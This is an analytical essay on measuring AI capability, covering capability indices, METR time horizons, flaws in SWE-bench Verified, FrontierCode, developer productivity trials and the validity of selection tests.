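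We could treat each benchmark item as an opponent. A model that solves 50% of the items has even odds of beating one, and a model that solves 33% has odds of one to two, so the first model is twice as strong. But this strength is only at answering those items. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, their odds differ by a factor of 2.25, but a teacher wouldn't call the first pupil 2.25 times as good at mathematics.

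### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the pace of progress and found one in April 2024. The best models had been gaining 0.35 units a year and then began to gain 0.69. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling they had chosen as their threshold. In simulated histories with no change of pace, their method still reported one 38% of the time on average. But METR's data suggested a similar change in the same year, when the doubling time fell from about seven months to four.

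An abrupt change of pace is better evidence than a gradual one, because it doesn't depend on having the right scale. Relabelling the scale smoothly, for example by taking logarithms, stretches the gains made just before and just after the break by nearly the same factor, so a pace that suddenly doubles on one scale also doubles on the other. A gradual speed-up can disappear when we relabel the scale.

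Lewis has a different objection, that the tests changed in 2024. Models trained to reason at length appeared that year, and so did many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. On average, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. If the new tests favour what the new models do best, the index could jump by more than general capability improved.

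METR's test similarly combines two kinds of task. About a quarter are very short, and most of the others require many steps. Two models that complete single steps 95% and 98% of the time look almost equal on one-step tasks, but they complete 20-step tasks 36% and 67% of the time. Progress may therefore seem to speed up once models master the short tasks and differ mainly on the long ones. If so, METR and Epoch may have found the same acceleration because their tests distort progress in the same way.

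Lewis concedes that this is far from conclusive, since the α in Epoch's formula is meant to allow for sharper benchmarks. One commenter on the essay suggested refitting the index with other curves, or using only benchmarks older than the model being scored. Lewis expects the acceleration to survive both checks, perhaps slightly weakened. He would not treat that as proof that the acceleration is real, but if it disappeared, that would be strong evidence against it.

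### What the trends can still predict

Another commenter objected that temperature has the same problem. Removing one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature, and a logarithmic scale of temperature would also be consistent. Engineers use whichever scale helps them predict what they need to know. This is a good reply to the demand for a single true scale, but a scale of AI capability still needs links to other quantities, as temperature has.

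Ho and colleagues found one. Their capability estimates predict time horizons with this formula:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, whose C is 2.65, the formula gives about 3 hours, close to METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. An increase of 0.19 in C doubles the horizon anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the published index, a doubling took roughly 5 points on it. The formula accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Epoch's steady rise and METR's exponential one are therefore largely the same trend in different units, as Lewis and a commenter point out.

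This link gives equal gaps on the index a limited practical meaning. The two measures are not fully independent, because both use an S-curve and draw heavily on programming and reasoning. The formula can also mislead about particular models. For example, Astra's 2-point lead over Fable 5.1 should mean that its horizon is about a third longer, but METR's tasks are mostly about software, and Fable leads on Epoch's software benchmarks.

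A trend can be useful even if its scale doesn't measure amounts of capability. METR found that an exponential curve fitted models' time horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line. Cotra used the trend to forecast the longest horizon at the end of 2026. Extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and she guessed 24. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she concluded that her forecasts had been much too low. Because the forecast was in hours, new measurements could count against it without anyone deciding whether a model with a 24-hour horizon is twice as capable as one with a 12-hour horizon.

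### Time saved and money as units

Because no capability scale has generally accepted units, Lewis considers economic measures the least bad. Time saved has a true zero and equal units. If a translation takes ten hours unaided, eight with one model and six with another, the second model saves twice as much time. But the result applies only to that translator and that text. Someone who could do the job in five hours might save nothing with either model.

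We can add up such savings across different kinds of work by measuring them in money. The amount a company will pay to upgrade from one model to another shows how much the improvement is worth to it, but that amount also depends on the alternatives. If a rival releases an equally good model for free, the company will pay almost nothing to upgrade, even though the new model is as capable as before. And where the winner takes most of the business, a slight advantage can be worth a lot of money, just as the best footballers earn many times more than players who are only a little worse.

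Economic effects can also lag behind test results or fail to match them. Lewis notes that time horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's estimates of AI's effect on programmers ranged from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speedup. Revenue is easier to measure, but even a trend in a good unit can be unsafe to extrapolate. As one commenter pointed out, if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its recent pace, it would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

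## Coding skill as a test case

Coding should be easier to measure than reasoning or intelligence, because anyone can run a program and see whether it works. But people who hire programmers want more than working code. Suppose a charity asks a programmer to let donors download receipts from its website. The code works if donors get correct receipts. It is easy to maintain if other programmers can update the charity's address in one place rather than forty. The programmer has understood the request if they realise that donors need one receipt a year for their tax returns, not one for each donation. A programmer with good judgement might also discover that the payment company already emails such receipts, and advise the charity not to build the feature.

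A programmer can be good at some parts of coding and bad at others, so anyone designing a test of coding skill has to decide which parts to cover.

### Testing programmers

Employers face the same problem when they assess programmers. In 2014 Bergersen, Sjøberg and Dybå wrote that there was still no valid and efficient way to measure programming skill, and they built a test. Sixty-five professional developers from eight countries spent two days solving 19 Java programming tasks. The researchers used the Rasch model to turn the results into a scale of skill. They judged the test's internal statistics satisfactory, and the scores correlated with other information about the developers as theory predicted.

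Scoring such tasks means weighing speed against quality. A scorer might give 0 for code that fails, 1 for code that works, and 2 for code that works and took less than an hour. A fast programmer would then get 2s and a slow, careful one 1s, but a longer time limit would erase the difference. Sixty-five people is also a small sample for estimating a task's difficulty. If half of them solve it, the estimate could easily be off by half a unit on the Rasch scale, which changes the odds of success by a factor of about 1.6.

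Test scores are more convincing if they correlate with something outside the test. Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl (2019) asked 104 professional developers to estimate how much work several programming tasks would take, then tested their programming skill. On the larger tasks, the least skilled developers gave the lowest and most over-optimistic estimates, so a client who hires the developer with the lowest estimate may be choosing the least skilled one.

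How much programmers differ in productivity is an older controversy. In 1968 Harold Sackman and colleagues reported that the slowest of 12 experienced programmers took 28 times as long as the fastest to debug a program. Figures like this led to the popular claim that the best programmers are ten times as productive as the worst. Lutz Prechelt objected in 1999 that the 28-fold difference came from comparing people who had worked under different conditions, some at a live terminal and others by submitting jobs and waiting for the output.

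The ratio of the slowest time to the fastest also grows with the number of people tested. Suppose about two-thirds of programmers take between 0.625 and 1.6 times the typical time for a task. The slowest of 12 programmers would take around 5 times as long as the fastest, and the slowest of 100 around 11 times, although both groups come from the same population.

A tenfold difference in time also doesn't show a tenfold difference in skill. The Rasch scale has no true zero, so "ten times as skilled" has no meaning on it. Differences on the scale can instead be read as ratios of the odds of success, and a lead of 2.3 units means ten times the odds. If one programmer has a 50% chance of solving a task, a programmer 2.3 units ahead has a 91% chance.

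### Code that works

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of coding for language models. Models try to fix bugs reported in 12 open-source projects, and their fixes are checked with hidden tests written by the projects' programmers. OpenAI created this version of the benchmark in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 items, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed fair.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark in February 2026. At least six engineers examined each of 138 items that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the items.

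The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the items, was a test that required details a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests requires a function named "get_annotation", which the bug report doesn't mention, so a model that fixes the bug but picks another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. One of these items comes from a change that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. The tests cover all three bugs, but the model receives a description of only one.

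OpenAI audited only items that o3 had trouble solving, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI found 82 faulty items, or 16% of the 500, and the unaudited items may contain more faults. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the items were faulty, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

Claude Fable 5 led the table in June 2026 with 95%, but no model could score above 84% if the 82 items were really impossible. Unless someone had repaired the items, the model must have passed at least 57 of them.

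OpenAI's evidence suggests that a model could pass faulty items by remembering its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a setting called "edit_only", which the bug report doesn't mention. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. OpenAI also gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only the ID number of the bug about Django usernames that end in a line break, and Gemini reproduced the bug report and the official fix. A strong model might also pass some faulty items by guessing what the test's author wanted, and the total score doesn't show how many it guessed and how many it remembered.

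Anthropic's models had led SWE-bench Verified for most of its history, according to METR (2026), so OpenAI had a commercial reason to drop it. But anyone can compare OpenAI's examples with the public bug reports, and OpenAI criticized SWE-bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended, just as strongly. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The engineers who reviewed the tasks thought the problem in 9.4% of the benchmark was that the tests covered so little that an incomplete solution could pass.

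Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, avoids tests that depend on the details of one particular fix. A model can run an existing program but can't see its source code, and has to write a new program that produces exactly the same output. The new program can use any function names. The benchmark's 25 programs range from compression tools to programming-language interpreters, and the model never sees some of the tests.

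Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests, and the test they failed was for a rarely used command. Few customers would consider that a failure, but it would count as one under SWE-bench's scoring rule.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56% and that every model failed the most complex programs. Import AI (2026) quotes an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Epoch AI now keeps a leaderboard based on 15 of the programs, each rebuilt in two programming languages and attempted three times. With so few programs, a score near 50% has a standard error of roughly 9 to 13 points, depending on how closely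 a model's results in the two languages agree.

The models may have seen these open-source programs in training, but memorisation is probably not the main reason for their success. They rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild others that they seemed to have memorised.

MirrorCode is good evidence that models can write large programs that work. But it tests almost nothing else, because a model can find out what the new program should do by running the old one.

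### Code that maintainers would accept

Every open-source project has maintainers, who decide which proposed changes to merge. METR asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

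The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted about 68% of them. METR therefore counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its changes. After this adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower on average with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

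The adjustment is imprecise because it relies on only 47 human-written changes. Their true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The gap would still be about 16 points if the rate were 55%, and it is 35 points with no adjustment.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the bug or broke something else, so the automatic tests had missed faults in how the code worked. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5's code was considerably worse in these ways than code from Anthropic's models.

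An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used larger changes and an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model passed the automatic tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks. METR's staff closely examined 15 attempts and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the automatic tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three lacked proper documentation. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish such a change. The original tasks had taken 1.3 hours on average, so code that isn't ready to merge might still save a programmer time.

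METR doesn't conclude from either comparison that the models can't write mergeable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented some rejections.

It would be slow and expensive to have maintainers review every new model's work. The software company Cognition tried to write down their standards in advance. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark for which more than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task setting the task and the criteria for grading it. The grading uses several kinds of check:

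| What the maintainer wants | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| The code works | Runs tests, which a language model can adapt if the solution uses different names |
| The model's own tests catch the bug | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| The change is no larger than it needs to be | Limits which files and how many lines may change |
| The code is readable and follows the project's conventions | Asks a language model to compare the change with written criteria |

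A maintainer marks some criteria as blocking. If a change fails any of these, it scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria that it meets.

In one task, a project requires all its warnings to go through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same message either way, but if a programmer later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. Running the program today would not reveal this fault, but a blocking criterion catches it.

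Lu and colleagues had each author test their own criteria, first by trying to pass with a bad solution and then by writing a good solution that the criteria might wrongly reject. Most benchmark makers are less careful. A stronger check would be to show maintainers new, unlabelled changes and compare their decisions with the scores.

### What the request leaves unsaid

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, a thorough programmer who is asked to fix a bug in one part of a program also fixes the same bug in a similar part that the request doesn't mention.

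This looks like the fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where tests checked for things the model hadn't been told, except that here a good programmer could have worked out the requirement. A programmer who reads the surrounding code can find the second bug, but nobody could infer the name "get_annotation" from the bug report. Spelling out every requirement makes a benchmark fairer, but then it can't test whether a model understands what people want. Testing that means leaving some requirements out, which works only if the benchmark's makers judge correctly what a programmer could infer.

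When Cognition released the new version, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%. In November Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 with a score of 49.1%, the highest in Anthropic's own comparison. Maintainers might still merge more than half of the changes from a model that scores below 50%, because a change that passes every blocking criterion can lose points for style. The share of changes that pass is therefore at least as high as the score. If passing changes earned 85% of the points on average, a score of 45.5% would mean that about 54% of the changes passed.

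Results for Cognition's own model, SWE-2, show how much depends on the choice of benchmark. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares it with GPT-6 Astra on several tests, including Terminal-Bench, in which models carry out tasks by typing commands. The FrontierCode 2.0 scores come from the later announcement:

| Benchmark | SWE-2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 92.8% | 89.9% |
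| Terminal-Bench 4 | 27.3% | 57.9% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 23.9% | 42.8% |

The two models are close on the older version of each benchmark and far apart on the newer one. SWE-2 may score lower on FrontierCode 2.0 because it is worse at working out what people want, or because it has more trouble with large tasks. The reference solutions in FrontierCode 2.0 alter 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. The gap also appears on Terminal-Bench 4, even though a task Cognition quotes from that benchmark spells out what the program must do, what it can leave out and how much faster it has to run. To separate the two explanations, Cognition could give models the same tasks twice, once with the usual short request and once with every requirement written out. The difference between the two scores would show how much a model's score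 drops when it fails to infer what it wasn't told.

Cognition has a stake in the results, but it published a table in which its own model fell from third of eight to sixth. A greater worry is that outsiders can't examine the tasks, which Cognition keeps private so that models won't train on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page rates that version "Not enough info".

### Time saved at work

Another way to assess a model's coding ability is to test whether it helps people with their normal work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this kind, run at METR. Sixteen developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, listed 246 real tasks. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor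 Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. An earlier trial had found that AI made programmers 56% faster, but their task was to write a simple web server that passed automatic tests they could see, which is more like a benchmark item than ordinary programming work.

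Becker and colleagues looked for possible causes of the slowdown. The developers knew their code very well, the projects averaged more than a million lines, and the AI often lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. These findings don't show that AI slows down programmers who are new to a project or starting a small one.

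METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 METR (2026) reported these results alongside the original one:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
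| 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the new figures unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

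Holding back tasks can hide much of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, so it saves 5 hours out of 20, or 25%. If the developer holds back three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving will be only 2 hours out of 14, or 14%.

Asking people how much AI helps them avoids this problem, but their estimates may be wrong. In a survey from May 2026, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. But in spring 2025, the developers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI while believing that it sped them up. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about that result. The value AI adds can also differ from the time it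 saves. Epoch AI points out that engineers without AI would build less, or build something else, so the time they would need to write the same code by hand overstates what they save.

Unlike a benchmark, a trial lets every part of coding skill affect the result. If the model misunderstands a request or writes code that the project won't accept, the developer loses time fixing it. But the result also depends on the developer, the tools and the project, and it doesn't show which of these, or the model, caused a delay. The result is also imprecise. METR would need about 3,400 tasks to narrow the first trial's interval to about 5 points either side. At two hours a task and $150 an hour, the wages for comparing one set of tools with no AI would be about $1 million. Newer models would probably have replaced the ones in the trial by the time the developers finished.

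### What no test has reached

Each method covers different parts of coding skill:

| Method | Does the code work? | Can others maintain it? | Is it what was wanted? | Should anyone have built it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes, as far as its tests go | No | Very little | No |
| MirrorCode | Yes, for whole programs | No | No | No |
| Maintainers' review | Yes | In the reviewer's opinion | Partly | Only if the change does too much |
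| FrontierCode | Yes | By written criteria | Yes, where the code gives clues | Only if the change does too much |
| Productivity trial | Yes | Only until the project accepts it | Yes | No, because the developers chose the tasks |

SWE-bench doesn't test judgement about what not to build, partly because of where its items come from. Every item began as a bug report that the maintainers acted on. Requests they rejected never became items, so a model that writes code whenever asked loses no points. This could matter in practice, since Becker and colleagues found that developers produced 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work when they could use AI, though it isn't clear how much of the extra code was unnecessary.

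Benchmark makers could test some of this judgement by including requests that maintainers turned down. Suppose a user reports a bug, but the program is doing what its manual describes. The right response is to explain this and leave the code alone, and software can easily check whether the model changed anything. The benchmark would have to mix such requests with real bugs, or a model that never changed any code would get full marks. It is much harder to test a model's judgement about whether a company should build a new product, because nobody finds out how the alternative would have turned out.

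Maintainability is also less well tested than it appears in the table, because a maintainer who reviews a change is only predicting how easy the code will be to work with. A direct test would give two models' versions of a program to other programmers, ask them all to add the same feature, and compare how long they take. The result might depend on whether those programmers are people or AI systems. METR suggests that documentation and formatting might matter less when AI systems do the programming, since they have better short-term memory and more memorised knowledge than people, but considers this somewhat unlikely. If it is true, code that slows down a person might not slow down a model, and a company would have to decide which of them it expects to maintain its software.

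## What test scores predict

A company choosing a language model may not care what coding skill or reasoning really is. It wants to know which model will do its work best. If a score predicts that, it may be good enough even if nobody can say what it measures. This pragmatic position rests on a short argument:

1. People use scores to make decisions, such as which applicant to hire or which model to buy.
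2. A score improves a decision to the extent that it predicts how each choice would turn out.
3. This score predicts that well.
4. So the score is good enough for this decision, whatever it measures.

A score can predict how well a candidate will do without measuring the quality that makes the candidate good, though people often conclude that it measures that quality too. Suppose that expensive language models usually do better work than cheap ones. A buyer could then use price to guess at quality, but halving a model's price wouldn't make it less skilled. In Messick and Kane's terms, the evidence would support predicting the quality of a model's work from its price, but not interpreting the price as a measure of its skill.

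The argument still needs measurement, because premise 3 requires a way to find out how the choices turned out. Studies of employees mostly rely on supervisors' ratings, which also contain errors. METR's trials with software developers measured working time, which is a better outcome, but they were slow and expensive.

### Ability tests and job performance

For about a century, psychologists have studied how well tests predict job performance. Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998) summarised 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing employees. It put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51.

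Schmidt and Hunter consider prediction the most important property of a selection test, because a test's economic value is proportional to the correlation between its scores and job performance. Suppose a one-standard-deviation difference in performance is worth $20,000 a year, and a company hires people who score one standard deviation above the average applicant. If the correlation is 0.51, each of them is worth about $10,200 a year more than an applicant picked at random, even if the company has no theory of mental ability.

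*Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered the estimated correlation to 0.31, which would reduce the gain to $6,200. If two applicants are picked at random, the one with the higher score will be the better employee about 67% of the time with a correlation of 0.51 and about 60% of the time with 0.31, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

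The two estimates differ mainly because of range restriction. Employers want to know how well a test predicts performance among all applicants, but they only see the performance of the people they hire. If they hire people with high scores, those people's scores vary less than the scores of all applicants, which weakens the correlation.

Suppose the correlation among all applicants is 0.50, and we choose units in which performance has a variance of 1. Test scores then account for 0.50², or 0.25, of that variance, and everything else accounts for 0.75. Now suppose the scores of the people hired are only half as spread out. Halving the spread divides the variance by four, so test scores account for only 0.0625, while the other 0.75 stays the same. The new correlation is:

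√(0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.75)) = 0.28

Each extra point on the test still goes with the same average gain in performance, so the test hasn't become worse. If researchers find a correlation of 0.28 among employees and know that the employees' scores are half as spread out as the applicants', they can work back to the applicants' correlation of 0.50. But if the employees' scores were actually as spread out as the applicants', 0.28 was already right, and the correction nearly doubles it.

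Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier researchers often overcorrected in this way. Many of the original studies tested employees whose employers hadn't used test scores to hire them. They expect little range restriction in such studies, and recommend making no correction without good evidence of how much the spread of scores had narrowed.

Other industrial psychologists object that this makes the tests look too weak. An employer who never used the test may still have turned away many people who would have scored low on it, because they lacked qualifications or interviewed badly. Critics also say the new estimate should have allowed for how complex the jobs were. The dispute is hard to settle because few of the old studies recorded the scores of the people who weren't hired.

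Sackett and colleagues still consider selection tests useful. But structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions, may predict job performance better than ability tests do, according to *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?*, published by SIOP, the American society of industrial psychologists.

### Admission tests and college grades

*Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) compares students' test scores with their first-year grades at several of the most selective American colleges. Students with the highest possible score on the SAT or ACT, the two main admission tests, had grades 0.43 points higher on a four-point scale than students with 1200 on the SAT or 25 on the ACT. School grades predicted much less. According to the Overdeck Family Foundation, students with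 a perfect school average of 4.0 had college grades less than 0.1 points higher than those with 3.2. Friedman and colleagues also found that the tests didn't underpredict the college grades of students from less advantaged backgrounds.

A 2020 University of Chicago study found that school grades predicted college graduation better than ACT scores. In The Brown Daily Herald's *SAT, ACT scores more predictive of academic success at Ivy Plus schools* (2024), Elaine Allensworth, who worked on that study, points out that it followed a general population of school students before any college had selected them. The studies also measured different outcomes, and finishing a degree takes persistence that a year's grades may not show.

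Range restriction probably weakens the correlation between school and college grades at selective colleges, where nearly everyone had excellent school grades. But it can't explain why students who had a 4.0 at school get college grades so close to those of students who had a 3.2, because narrowing the range doesn't change how much college grades rise with each extra point. More likely, these colleges admit a student with a 3.2 only if something else impresses them, such as very demanding courses, and whatever impressed them also helps the student at college. School grades that predict college grades well among all school leavers can therefore predict them badly among the students a selective college admits.

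### Choosing between the best two models

A benchmark can track years of progress in language models and still be of little help in choosing between the current best two, because the leading models, like the students at a selective college, have a narrow range of scores. Suppose that, across all the models of the past three years, a benchmark correlates at 0.90 with how useful the models are at work. If we pick two of these models at random, the one with the higher score will be more useful about 86% of the time. Now suppose the current leaders' scores are a tenth as spread out, while the other influences on usefulness vary as much as before. Among the leaders, the correlation falls to 0.20, and the higher-scoring model is more useful only about 56% of the time.

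The leading models score close together. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Lee put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, 2 points behind GPT-6 Astra. Mantell and Stewart gave Fable 166 in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, so two of Epoch's own figures for Fable differ by as much as the gap Lee found between the two models.

Researchers would also struggle to find out whether a benchmark predicts usefulness among the leading models. They would need to measure the usefulness of nearly 100 models to tell a correlation of 0.20 from zero, and there are never that many at the frontier at one time.

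### Rating items by what they demand

A user often wants to know whether a model will succeed at a particular task. The model's average score can't help with this, since it gives the same prediction for the easiest item and the hardest. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called ADeLe to try to predict success on each item from what that item demands.

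They wrote 18 rating scales, each running from 0 for no demand to "5+" for very high demand. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people think, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the item is and how long a competent person would need for it. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might rate 4 for understanding what other people think and 0 for reasoning about quantities. A nineteenth number measures how hard it is to guess the answer.

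The language model GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample of items, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with ratings that five people had agreed on. The ADeLe Team used the ratings to check 14 benchmarks and found that nine didn't adequately test any of the abilities their makers said they tested, often because the items covered too narrow a range of difficulty.

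Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the items. They define a model's ability on a scale as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, using only items on which no other demand is higher. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and solved 62% of the items used to calculate that figure. Repeating the hardest of those items 500 times would lower its average below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Adding other models to the study wouldn't change its ability either, whereas in factor analysis and item response theory a model's result depends partly on which other models are tested.

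To make predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model on the ratings and on that model's successes and failures. The program combines many decision trees, which sort items by questions such as whether the logical demand is above 3. Suppose we pick one item that the model solved and one that it failed. A program that guessed would give the solved item the higher chance of success half the time. Averaged over the models, with more weight on the stronger ones, the trained programs did so this often:

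| Items to predict | Solved item rated higher |
|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 84% |
| Items from tasks left out of the training | 81% |
| Items from benchmarks left out of the training | 75% |

A rival predictor, a Llama model trained on the text of the questions, took 300 hours of training on a graphics chip for each model, compared with 4 seconds on a laptop for the decision trees. It did as well as the trees on familiar tasks but fell to 79% on new tasks and dropped sharply on new benchmarks. This is strong evidence that the ratings capture something that makes items hard in general, not just quirks of particular benchmarks. But at 75%, many predictions about single items are still wrong, and the items are written questions rather than long jobs.

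Zhou and colleagues also describe the abilities they measure as values on a ratio scale, like length. The successful predictions don't support this. Decision trees use almost only the order of the ratings, so relabelling levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would barely change the predictions.

### Benchmarks and paid work

Leading models fail at much of the real work that testers give them, including work outside programming. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, and the best two met 65% of the requirements on average. But Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as data analysis, than at work that needs judgement. Fable 5.1 had many of Epoch's graphics as examples, but it put so much into a chart that readers couldn't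 take in the point, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one. Hong and colleagues had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates it.

In November, Hong found that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of Epoch's index, also fell short of the standard for employees. This is good evidence that a model with a record benchmark score may be unable to do a job unaided. Benchmark scores could still predict performance at work, including failure. The index may rank models correctly by how much of the work they get right, but six models are too few to tell whether it does.

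The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and graphic design. People judge whether each result is at least as good as the one a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index first appeared. More recently, GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3%, and Claude Fable 5 15.8%. So newer models do better at freelance work as well as on benchmarks, though they also had better harnesses, which may account for part of the gain.

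Percentages don't carry over from one test to another. A reader of Hong and colleagues' article pointed out that GPT-5 completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects, although it scored 57% on the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues. To predict success at freelance work from a benchmark, one would first have to find out which scores correspond to which success rates. A composite score can also mislead about a particular job. Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on their benchmark of professional work but call it bad at software engineering.

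Success at the parts of a job may not predict success at the whole. AI systems can already write research software, create datasets and improve a result when told which number to raise. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether they can carry out a whole research project. The models had to discover a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that paper's method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempts achieved 15% of the method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. These are early results based on a single method, and another discovery might have been easier to match.

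### When new models are built differently

A correlation describes the models that researchers have already tested, and it may not hold for new ones. For example, price might predict quality for years, until a company sells an excellent model cheaply. A buyer who knew only the correlation, and not the reason for it, would be unable to anticipate this change and could choose the wrong model.

Something similar happened with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among ordinary models, larger ones tend to have more knowledge and reason better, so a knowledge test could have roughly predicted reasoning ability. Zhou and colleagues' 15 models include small ones that DeepSeek trained to imitate a much larger reasoning model. These have little knowledge for models that reason so well, and even one with 7 billion parameters shows clear gains in logic and mathematics.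 Anyone predicting their reasoning ability from their knowledge scores would have underestimated it, and could not have detected the error from those scores.

Zhou and colleagues' prediction accuracy also fell on new benchmarks, by 5 to 11 points for reasoning models and 1 to 6 points for the others. But each program had learned from the model whose results it was predicting, so this doesn't test whether a rule learned from one kind of model works for another. Zhou and colleagues mostly blame the drop on a shortage of varied and very difficult items.

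Users can check their predictors against results whenever a new kind of model appears. This works if mistakes do little harm and show up quickly. A company that uses a model to draft replies to customers can have its staff grade 200 drafts in a week. A hospital can't wait to see which model misses a dangerous combination of drugs, because such cases are rare and missing one can kill a patient.

ADeLe partly answers the objection. Testers run each new model on the same items to build its profile, so they don't have to assume that it resembles older models. They can also rate a new task and check whether it demands more than any item they have used. But this works only for demands that the scales include. The first version covers only text, so testers would get no warning that a model that reasons well draws cluttered charts.

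## What happens to a test when people aim at it

A score can predict good work for years and then stop because people start trying to raise it. Around 1970, schools in Texarkana paid outside contractors to teach children who had fallen behind. The contractors' pay depended on how much each child's test score rose, and they taught the answers to questions on the final test. In their defense, they said the agreed goal was to raise scores on that one test.

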